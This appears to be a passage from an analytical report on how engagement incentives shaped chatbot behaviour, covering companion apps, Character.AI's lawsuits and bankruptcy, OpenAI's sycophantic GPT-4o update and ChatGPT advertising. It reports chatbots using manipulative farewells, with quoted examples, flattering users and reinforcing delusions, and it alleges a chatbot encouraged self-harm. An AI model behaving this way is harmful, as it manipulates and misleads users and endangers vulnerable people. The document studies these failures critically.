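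A one-week test like Meta's would have measured these versions when they were near their most appealing. Chai's thirty-day tests were long enough, but they measured only whether people came back. Each week, either company could ask a sample of users in each test group how much they enjoyed the chats and whether they had tried to cut down. It could also measure their loneliness and sleep at the start and end of the test. If a new version raised retention while enjoyment held steady and loneliness fell, the companies' case would be strong. If retention rose while enjoyment fell and more users tried and failed to cut down, that would suggest compulsion.

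The results would also have to show the heaviest users separately. Suppose 90 people chat for 10 minutes a week and 10 people chat for 90 minutes. Average use would rise by 19.4%, Meta's best result for depth, either if everyone chatted 19.4% more or if the ten heavy users went from 90 minutes to 125 and nobody else changed.

### Which companies publish

Chai and Meta may not be typical of companies that make social chatbots. Companies might publish an engagement objective because they see nothing wrong with it, in which case they are probably less cautious than the rest. Or their rivals might have the same objective and not disclose it, in which case the companies that publish are just more open. Chai's record fits both explanations. In January 2024, well after the Belgian reports, Chai was still comparing chatbots by engagement and retention in *Blending Is All You Need* (2024).

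This makes it risky to conclude from these cases that a published engagement objective predicts harm. Readers can consider Chai's training objective alongside the death in Belgium because Chai published a paper. They could not do this for a company that trained its chatbot the same way but published nothing. Nie and colleagues note that the methods of Character.AI and Replika remain opaque. To find out whether engagement objectives distinguish harmful chatbots from harmless ones, researchers would need the objectives of companies that have not published them.

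## Companion apps and the record of Character.AI

People use companion chatbots mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Most makers have not published what they train these chatbots to do, but outsiders can still test how the chatbots behave. Character.AI is one of the most popular, and lawsuits and a bankruptcy have exposed business figures that the company kept private while it was growing. We can therefore ask whether publishing those figures earlier would have helped anyone.

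### How six apps respond to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues found that people said goodbye to the chatbot before closing the app in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three datasets, and that longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye. A goodbye is useful to a company that earns money from people's attention, because it identifies someone who is about to leave but is still reading.

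The researchers tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which were emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies | Carried advertising | Sold paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
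| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The paper's average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app. Including it lowers the average to 31.2%.

The manipulative replies used six tactics, and the researchers tested five of them. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, sent a goodbye and received one of the replies below. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

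| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Seconds in chat after goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the exit as too early | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 48 |
| Acting hurt or needy | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 | 70 |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 | 60 |
| Hinting at something unsaid | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 43 |
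| Pretending to restrain the user | "Grabs you by the arm" | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Continues the conversation as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| None (neutral reply) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 | 46 |

(Some replies used more than one tactic, and the second experiment used a slightly cooler neutral reply.)

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than a neutral goodbye did. The hint worked best. People who received it sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral goodbye. That is about sixteen times as many, but it added less than a minute and a half of conversation.

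Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect. Anger led people to send more messages without staying longer, probably because they were telling the chatbot off. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go. Many did so politely, including one person who suggested coming back after 8 pm after the chatbot had "grabbed" them.

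Pretending to restrain people raised their intention to stop using the app by 28 points, and acting hurt raised it by 24. The hint did not raise it. A company that ran A/B tests on farewells would therefore probably choose the hint, because it keeps people chatting longest and is least likely to make them quit the app.

The apps' actual replies don't fit that pattern. Hints made up only 16% of the manipulative replies, while hurt or needy ones, which held people for the shortest time and put many off, made up 21%. If companies had tuned these farewells to keep users, there would presumably be more hints and fewer needy replies. Some of the replies may come from language models imitating clingy characters in fiction. De Freitas and colleagues say they do not know whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something else.

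### The app with no manipulative farewells

Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and it markets itself as a "wellness buddy". The researchers predicted from public information that it would not manipulate people who said goodbye. None of its 200 replies did, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

It is harder to say whether the forecast was right because of Flourish's incentives or its design. Flourish was built for well-being and had no advertising or paid extras, so it differed from the other apps in both respects. Replika is the closest comparison because it also offers each user a single supportive companion. Replika sold paid extras, and its replies to 31% of farewells were manipulative, which is some evidence that incentives matter. But this is only one pair of apps, and they differ in other ways.

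Among the five more commercial apps, the revenue model predicted the rate poorly. PolyBuzz and Chai both carried advertising and sold extras, yet PolyBuzz's rate was more than four times Chai's. Chai, the company that had openly trained its chatbot for longer conversations, had the lowest rate of the five. It may have changed its training in the two years between its paper and this study, but the result still counts against the idea that a published engagement objective identifies the worst product.

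The choice of characters may explain some of the differences. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, where users can create characters, the researchers talked to randomly selected popular ones. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will object when the user says goodbye, regardless of what the company rewards.

### Investors and the feedback loop

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (a different De Freitas wrote the farewell study), founded Character Technologies in 2021 and released Character.AI in September 2022. The app let people create characters and talk to them. The company's public statements from the following months give a fair idea of its priorities.

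In March 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it was investing in Character.AI, in a funding round that raised $150 million and valued the company at $1 billion. In a blog post quoted by Futurism, the firm's partner Sarah Wang praised companies that build a "magical data feedback loop", in which people's use of a product helps improve the model behind it.

Wang's phrase shows that investors valued engagement as a source of data as well as a sign of growth, but an outsider could not tell from it which training objective Character.AI used. A company can train a model on conversations as extra text, which mainly teaches the model to talk like its characters, or it can reward replies that keep people talking, as Chai did.

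A month later Shazeer said in an interview that the plan was to "launch as fast as we can", according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026). Asked why Google had not released LaMDA, the conversational model both founders had worked on there, he said large companies worry about products that can say anything. The state presents this as evidence that the founders knew the risks. Its account is weak on dates, since it says the company was founded in 2021 but also that the founders left Google after a controversy over LaMDA in June 2022. The quotations were public at the time, though.

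Character.AI also marketed its app as safe for children aged 13 and over. Someone who put these facts together in April 2023 would have known that a company in a hurry, whose investors prized engagement, was offering teenagers a product that could say anything. They would have had good reason to test how the characters talked to a 14-year-old.

Reliable figures for how long people spent on the app are scarce. The website RoboRhythms gives an unofficial average of around two hours a day.

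### Lawsuits over teenagers

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He had killed himself that year, aged 14, after long conversations with the app's characters and a sexual and romantic relationship with one of them. Garcia alleged that the company had released a reckless product that abused her son emotionally and sexually. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the case, but the judge allowed it to proceed.

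Two families in Texas brought another suit, over children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot had told one of the children to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in 2025, replied that safety was now the top priority and that making the platform safe was a partnership between regulators, parents and the company. He also rejected the label "companion" and called Character.AI a role-play app. Users may have treated it as both. De Freitas and colleagues counted it among companion apps, and Setzer's relationship with a character was more than a game to him.

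On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and lower the limit over the following weeks. It attributed the change partly to questions from regulators, including the Federal Trade Commission, which had asked seven companies how they protect children and make money from engagement. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its peers'.

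Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, called the ban a good first step but said it left in place the features that make people, including adults, dependent. Jain also worried about cutting off teenagers suddenly. Replika users had earlier reported something like grief when that app removed erotic role-play.

Character.AI settled several of the lawsuits in early 2026. Those cases did not go to trial, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm or whether the company's incentives had caused the chatbots' behavior.

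Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, alleging that the company designed its characters to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing", and that the characters encouraged suicide and exposed minors to sexual content. The state also argues that children can get around the ban by entering a false birthdate, and that a replacement feature called Stories still shows them romantic and violent scenes. These are allegations, and a state suing a company will choose its founders' most damaging remarks.

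### What the bankruptcy filings revealed

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive at the time, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Adams also gave the court a detailed account of the company's finances, which Koebler (2026) first reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The monthly figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays Koebler's report. The 2026 figure is an average calculated from an eight-month total.

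| Item | Millions of dollars per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Subscription revenue at its peak | 2.8 |
| All revenue at its peak | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8–9 |

The company's revenue in its best month would not have covered a month of computing in any of these years, let alone salaries and lawyers. The filings, as reported, describe the user base only as large and engaged. Kentucky's complaint gives more than 20 million monthly users, citing a statistics website, while iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026) gives 12 million at the time of the bankruptcy. With 20 million users, computing in 2025 cost about 50 cents per user per month, while peak monthly revenue was about 27 cents per user.

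Anyone who saw these numbers in 2024 could have predicted that the company would run out of money unless it found new investors or a buyer, or sharply cut costs. They could also have predicted some of what it did next. It introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, moved to cheaper computing, and replaced its own models with adapted open ones. Users noticed, and one told 404 Media that the new model felt "lobotomized" (*lobotomized character ai is showing what ai enshittification looks like*).

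Character.AI's financial accounts would have been a poor warning of harm to teenagers. If anything, they suggest the company had a financial reason to limit heavy use by free users. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) notes that computing costs rise with every conversation, so a free user who chats all night loses the company money.

Suppose hypothetically that an hour of chat costs the company one cent in computing. A free user who chats for 60 hours a month costs it 60 cents and brings in nothing, unless long use eventually persuades them to subscribe. If the company then sells advertising worth two cents an hour, the same user yields a monthly profit of 60 cents, and each additional hour adds another cent. Advertising therefore gives the company a reason to encourage heavy use rather than just tolerate it.

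But advertising can't explain either Setzer's death or the app's manipulative farewells. Setzer died in 2024, before the app carried advertising, and De Freitas and colleagues also recorded the farewells without any. Until mid-2025, the pressure for engagement more likely came from the hope of subscriptions and from investors, who were paying for growth and data. The accounts record the investors' money as funding, which gives a reader little information about what they wanted in return. An analyst could have reasoned that a company losing this much money needs growth to attract investors, but that is true of many start-ups, and most of them do work unrelated to suicidal teenagers.

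The harm came before the insolvency, and the two were connected. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's investment banker told the court an earlier bank had approached about 28 possible buyers or partners. Those approached admired the product and its engaged users but thought the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great. Koebler reports that the company said the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. Both accounts may be true, since the lawsuits could have driven away a rescuer without causing the losses.

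The financial figures would have been a useful warning of one risk, that a failing company has fewer people to keep its product safe. *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by the day after the filing, 66 of the 86 employees had accepted jobs at Disney, which was buying a licence to some of the technology. Eighteen remained to look after an app with millions of users, and six of them were on the safety team.

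Outsiders would have needed figures about users to foresee harm to teenagers. State attorneys general say that minors held more than 2.1 million of the app's roughly 21 million US accounts. They also say that Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The public learned about the scores only because the company was about to sell them. If the company had published each quarter how many minors had high scores and how long they spent on the app, regulators would have had a much better warning than its financial accounts could provide.

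### Private chats as an asset

Character.AI's characters remember earlier conversations, and many people talked to the same one for weeks or months. The company stored every exchange, so running the app produced a large archive, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In a bankruptcy, a company sells its assets to pay its creditors. Disney wanted only a licence to some of the technology, for $20 million, which left the app and its archive for another buyer.

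On 14 November 2026, Character.AI named an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company incorporated the day before, which offered $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required it to reveal that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

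Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal depended on a court order that would transfer users' chats without asking for their consent again. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard sale contract included none of them.

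Forty-two attorneys general then asked the court to reject the sale. They said the data included chats and IP addresses, that each chat was linked to a user's profile, and that some users had confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors. They also quoted the privacy policy, in which the company had told users that it did not sell personal information.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denied that the sale was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that the new owner would keep the app running, that chats would transfer with the app so users could still access them, and that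 the transfer would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

The reply is partly convincing. An app whose characters forgot everyone overnight would be of little use to people attached to them, and leaving out minors meets the most serious objection. But the conversations of adults who confided in a chatbot will pass to an owner they did not choose, and the company does not say in its explanation what that owner may do with them later.

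The possibility of such a sale gives any companion app a reason to encourage people to confide in it and to store what they say. That reason was probably weak for Character.AI. Even if the buyer had paid nothing for the brand, the app or the models, the cash would come to about $1.30 per adult US account. There is no sign that anyone designed the characters with a sale in mind. But a financially healthier company might get a much better price for similar records, or use them to target advertising.

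Few users could have foreseen this. A list of the app's revenue sources in 2023 would not have included the chats, because nobody was paying for them, and the privacy policy suggested it would not happen. The most useful disclosure would have been a sentence on the sign-up page saying that the company kept all conversations and that a new owner might get them if the company failed.

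## The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025

Unlike companion chatbots, which are meant to act like friends, ChatGPT is a general assistant. By April 2025, about 500 million people a week were using it for anything from homework to medical questions. That month, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. The incentives behind this failure are unusually well documented, because OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong and The New York Times later interviewed dozens of OpenAI employees.

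### From launch to rollback

The update was a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April and finished the next day, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one person mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more alarming exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

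OpenAI monitored the reaction over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" and was much happier with the longer one that followed on 2 May. In the second account, OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to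 be subtle. It also admitted that its release notes had contained too little information.

### How the reward changed

The second account lists several changes in the update, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One was the additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

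Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal favours a candid reply over a flattering one by 2 points. A ratings signal that favours flattery by 1.2 points leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.8, and a change to memory that favours flattery by 1 point leaves it ahead by 1. With both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. (OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.)

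OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and its staff emphasized different causes in public. According to Georgetown Law, model designer Aidan McLaughlin blamed unintended effects of the update's initial system message, while Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company had used feedback with too little nuance. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes retraining the update without the ratings, which would have been the obvious way to measure their effect. The ratings are the leading suspected cause, and the laboratory experiments on user feedback make that plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

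### Why it passed the tests

The new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests and A/B tests. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than these impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, so a model that praised a well-meaning person's bad idea would pass. The omission is hard to excuse, because OpenAI had already published a rule against sycophancy in its models, its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests and to let personality problems block a launch, even when the A/B results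 are good.

Outsiders had some warning that OpenAI was testing less. Georgetown Law notes that two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported large cuts to the time and resources for safety testing, and that a few days later OpenAI dropped "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before a release. These were reasons to expect more mistakes, but not flattery in particular.

### Who said what to The New York Times

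Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously, so the claims about the update vary in how well they are supported:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Since early 2023 OpenAI had tracked how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month | Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, on the record |
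| By April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly was an important yardstick | The journalists, without naming a source |
| In A/B tests, people preferred the version that OpenAI released, known internally as HH | Four employees; OpenAI's account agrees |
| They were also more likely to come back to it daily | Four employees |
| The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off | A member of the team; OpenAI's account says much the same of "some expert testers" |
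| Staff created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy | Three employees |

The fourth row matters most. OpenAI had described its A/B test results only by saying that users seemed to like the model. If the employees are right, users given the update were also more likely to return daily, so both training and the launch decision favored flattery.

The investigation also reported that OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March that was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it as the default even though it knew GG had a milder form of the same problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI replaced GG in August with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions.

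The journalists found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Few of these crises can be due to HH, which was the default for only about four days. The newspaper looked for people in crisis, so its cases can't show how common such crises are. They also can't show whether ChatGPT caused the crises, because some of the people may have been ill already.

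After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI has no comparable figure for April because it was not searching conversations for psychological distress then.

An A/B test that tracks return rates would be very unlikely to detect harm on this scale. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version, and 70 of them (0.07%) would normally show signs of psychosis or mania. If the version doubled that number, and all 70 additional people came back every day when they otherwise would not have, the daily return rate would rise by 0.07 percentage points, which managers would see as a tiny improvement.

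Some OpenAI employees had worried about this kind of harm long before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on the company's technology, and staff debated whether to allow it after seeing how dependent some users had become. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the newspaper that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", and that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky.

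### How much an A/B test can shape a model

A/B tests arguably have little influence on a model's character. A company that tests a finished model learns whether to release it, which is one bit of information (a yes or no). Choosing the best of five candidates gives about 2.3 bits. Training uses far more information. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users rated one reply a week, OpenAI would receive five million ratings a week, each for a specific reply. Training on those ratings can teach a model which phrases please people.

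The April update partly supports this argument. HH was almost certainly flattering before the A/B test began, since OpenAI traces the problem to training. But the test still did a lot of damage. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update, kept a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. The number of bits limits how precisely such a choice can steer a model, but one choice can have a large effect if the candidates differ a lot. If four finalists are mildly flattering and the fifth is extremely flattering, 2.3 bits are enough to pick the fifth.

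Small effects can also accumulate over several updates. Suppose five finalists vary in flattery along a bell curve, and the correlation between flattery and return rates is only 0.3. The finalist with the highest return rate will be about 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than the average finalist. If each later set of five finalists varies in the same way around the previous winner, five updates will make the assistant about 1.7 standard deviations more flattering. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its second account. Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates fits a gradual drift, but it fits changes in training equally well.

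Another problem with the argument is that a single yes-or-no answer can do a lot of good. If failing a sycophancy test could have blocked a launch, that one extra answer would probably have been enough to stop the April update.

### Time spent and return rates

On 4 August 2025 OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, an unusually direct statement of its product goals. The company wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. It argued that people whom ChatGPT really helps will subscribe for the long term.

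Giving up time spent as a measure of success is an improvement, if OpenAI's teams follow the statement, because rambling answers and needless questions increase time spent. OpenAI also had some evidence that heavy use is a bad sign. In a month-long study of 981 people that it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though lonely people may simply use it more.

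Return rates are harder to interpret, because people come back to an assistant for different reasons. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 users of three versions:

| | Current version | More accurate version | More flattering version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return because it solved a problem | 450 | 480 | 440 |
| Return because they enjoy the praise | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Weekly return rate | 50% | 53% | 53% |

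The more flattering version solves fewer people's problems than the current one, but it scores as well on the dashboard as the more accurate version. OpenAI could tell the flattering and accurate versions apart by asking a sample of users whether they had finished what they came to do, or by checking which kinds of conversation had become more common.

Being useful can lower the return rate. A man who gets a clear explanation of his blood test may have no reason to open the app the next day, while a man who gets vague reassurance about an imagined illness may ask again every day. The interval over which a company measures return therefore probably matters. Apart from work and study, few tasks need an assistant daily, so a daily target is likely to reward habit and companionship more than a monthly one would. A monthly target also gives people time to tire of the praise. OpenAI's statement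 mentions daily, weekly and monthly return without saying which of them affects launches, and it does not explain how the company measures whether people have done what they came for.

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set the only numerical target that has leaked, a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. Meeting that target didn't require flattery, since new customers would count too, but it was demanding so soon after some users had complained that GPT-5 was cold. That same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and OpenAI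 let customers choose its personality.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company aims to help users thrive and repeated that returning users show ChatGPT is useful. This may well be true of most of them. But according to the employees, the April testers also came back more often, and OpenAI itself concluded that the version they were testing was a mistake.

### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits.

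In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes the most explicit allegation about incentives, that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic to draw people into longer conversations, which would supply training data and lead users to buy more expensive subscriptions. It also alleges that ChatGPT convinced one user, Allan Brooks, that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery and told him to upgrade to a paid subscription to develop the theory, and that he did so at once. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

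Brooks's case shows how a subscription business can profit from a delusion, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI planned to. The complaint's passages on sycophancy rely on press reports and academic studies rather than internal documents. They also cite a finding that ChatGPT says "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but that ratio means little unless we know how often "yes" was the right answer. OpenAI's accounts describe an accident that better testing would have caught. A company can still benefit from an accident, and OpenAI's decision to keep GG after April would be better evidence of its priorities than the design of HH.

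Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their argument that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan violence. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of treating children as "lab rats" in a race to be the biggest or "have the most users". The states want financial penalties and further changes to ChatGPT.

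The states have yet to prove these claims. OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for young people and will keep improving them. According to company figures reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures are relevant to a claim that ChatGPT harms teenagers in general, but they don't answer the claim that it harms a vulnerable minority, whose long conversations would barely affect the average.

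Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents may have happened before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The watchdog group Common Sense Media has since found that some of those protections do not work as intended.

The eight states are suing mainly under consumer-protection laws, so the cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. If internal documents showed that teams were still working towards targets for time spent, the states could use OpenAI's August 2025 statement against it, much as lawyers used Mark Zuckerberg's testimony about Instagram. The suits might also answer questions that Georgetown Law raised in 2025, such as who approved the April update and what results it needed to pass.

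### A constant business and a new reward

In April 2025, OpenAI sold subscriptions to ChatGPT and offered a more limited free version. Neither carried advertising, which OpenAI added later. Subscriptions depend on renewals, which flattery might encourage, but this was also true of every earlier version of ChatGPT and every rival that sold subscriptions. OpenAI's revenue model was the same before the update, during it and after the rollback, so no one could have used it to predict that ChatGPT would become much more sycophantic in the last week of April.

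The new reward was a much more specific warning. Sharma and colleagues had already found that human raters favour agreement, and Williams and colleagues had found that training on users' own ratings can teach a model to please users at their expense. If OpenAI had disclosed that it was adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, researchers who knew this work would have had good reason to check the new model for sycophancy, and public tests already existed.

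Disclosing the reward change in the 24 April release notes would have revealed the problem only slightly sooner, because users noticed the flattery almost at once without knowing about the reward. To prevent the failure, OpenAI would have had to tell outside testers about the change and give them access to the model during its A/B test.

To be useful to an outsider, the disclosure would also have needed to say how much the influence of user ratings had grown. OpenAI's first account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models, so disclosing only that it used such ratings would not have distinguished this update from earlier ones. GG was already too sycophantic before OpenAI added the additional reward, which suggests that the new signal made an existing problem worse. OpenAI has not published the weight it gave the ratings before or after the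 change.

Even full disclosure might not have prevented the launch, since OpenAI released the update even though its own staff could know about the new reward, the A/B results and the testers' doubts. Outside researchers would have been under less pressure to release it, but they could have delayed it only if OpenAI listened to them. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, but it did not promise to disclose changes to the reward.

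## Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's revenue model stayed the same throughout the sycophancy episode but changed in 2026. On 16 January, OpenAI announced that it would put ads in ChatGPT and published the principles it would follow. It began showing ads 24 days later. Outsiders therefore learned of a new deployment incentive before it could have much effect, and they can still make predictions and test them.

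### The January principles

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles. The most important promise about ChatGPT's behaviour is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Another is that "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", which OpenAI had already said in August 2025. The company also promised to label ads, keep conversations private from advertisers, and always offer a way to use ChatGPT without ads.

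The ads would appear only on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. During the test, OpenAI would not show ads to people who said they were under 18 or seemed to be, and would not place them near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

Users can check some of these promises themselves, such as whether ads are labeled. They cannot see what OpenAI optimizes for, so they have to trust its promises about answers and time spent.

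OpenAI has repeated its promise about time spent much less often than its promise that ads do not influence answers. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the first test, and *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), from August, both restate that ads do not influence answers, but neither mentions time spent. Both posts refer back to the January principles, so the omission doesn't mean that OpenAI has dropped the promise. In June its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, also said the company was moving away from the "attention economy", according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI says we are clearly in the advertising business now*.

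Some early readers doubted that the principles would last. The programmer Manton Reece (2026) wrote that once a company makes money from ads, "it's hard not to optimize for more ads". Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, compared the modest sponsored links to the first ads on Google and Facebook, and noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats, objectives and ways of buying ads.

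### From one country to 89

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February with adults in the United States. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures for either. The test then expanded quickly. The September count is from Rijo (2026), *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, and the October figures are from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

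| Date in 2026 | Countries | Advertisers | People using ChatGPT each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | 1 | Not given | Hundreds of millions |
| 31 August | Over 40 | Tens of thousands | Over 1 billion |
| 24 September | 63 | Not given | Not given |
| 21 October | 89 | Over 100,000 since launch | Over 1.2 billion |

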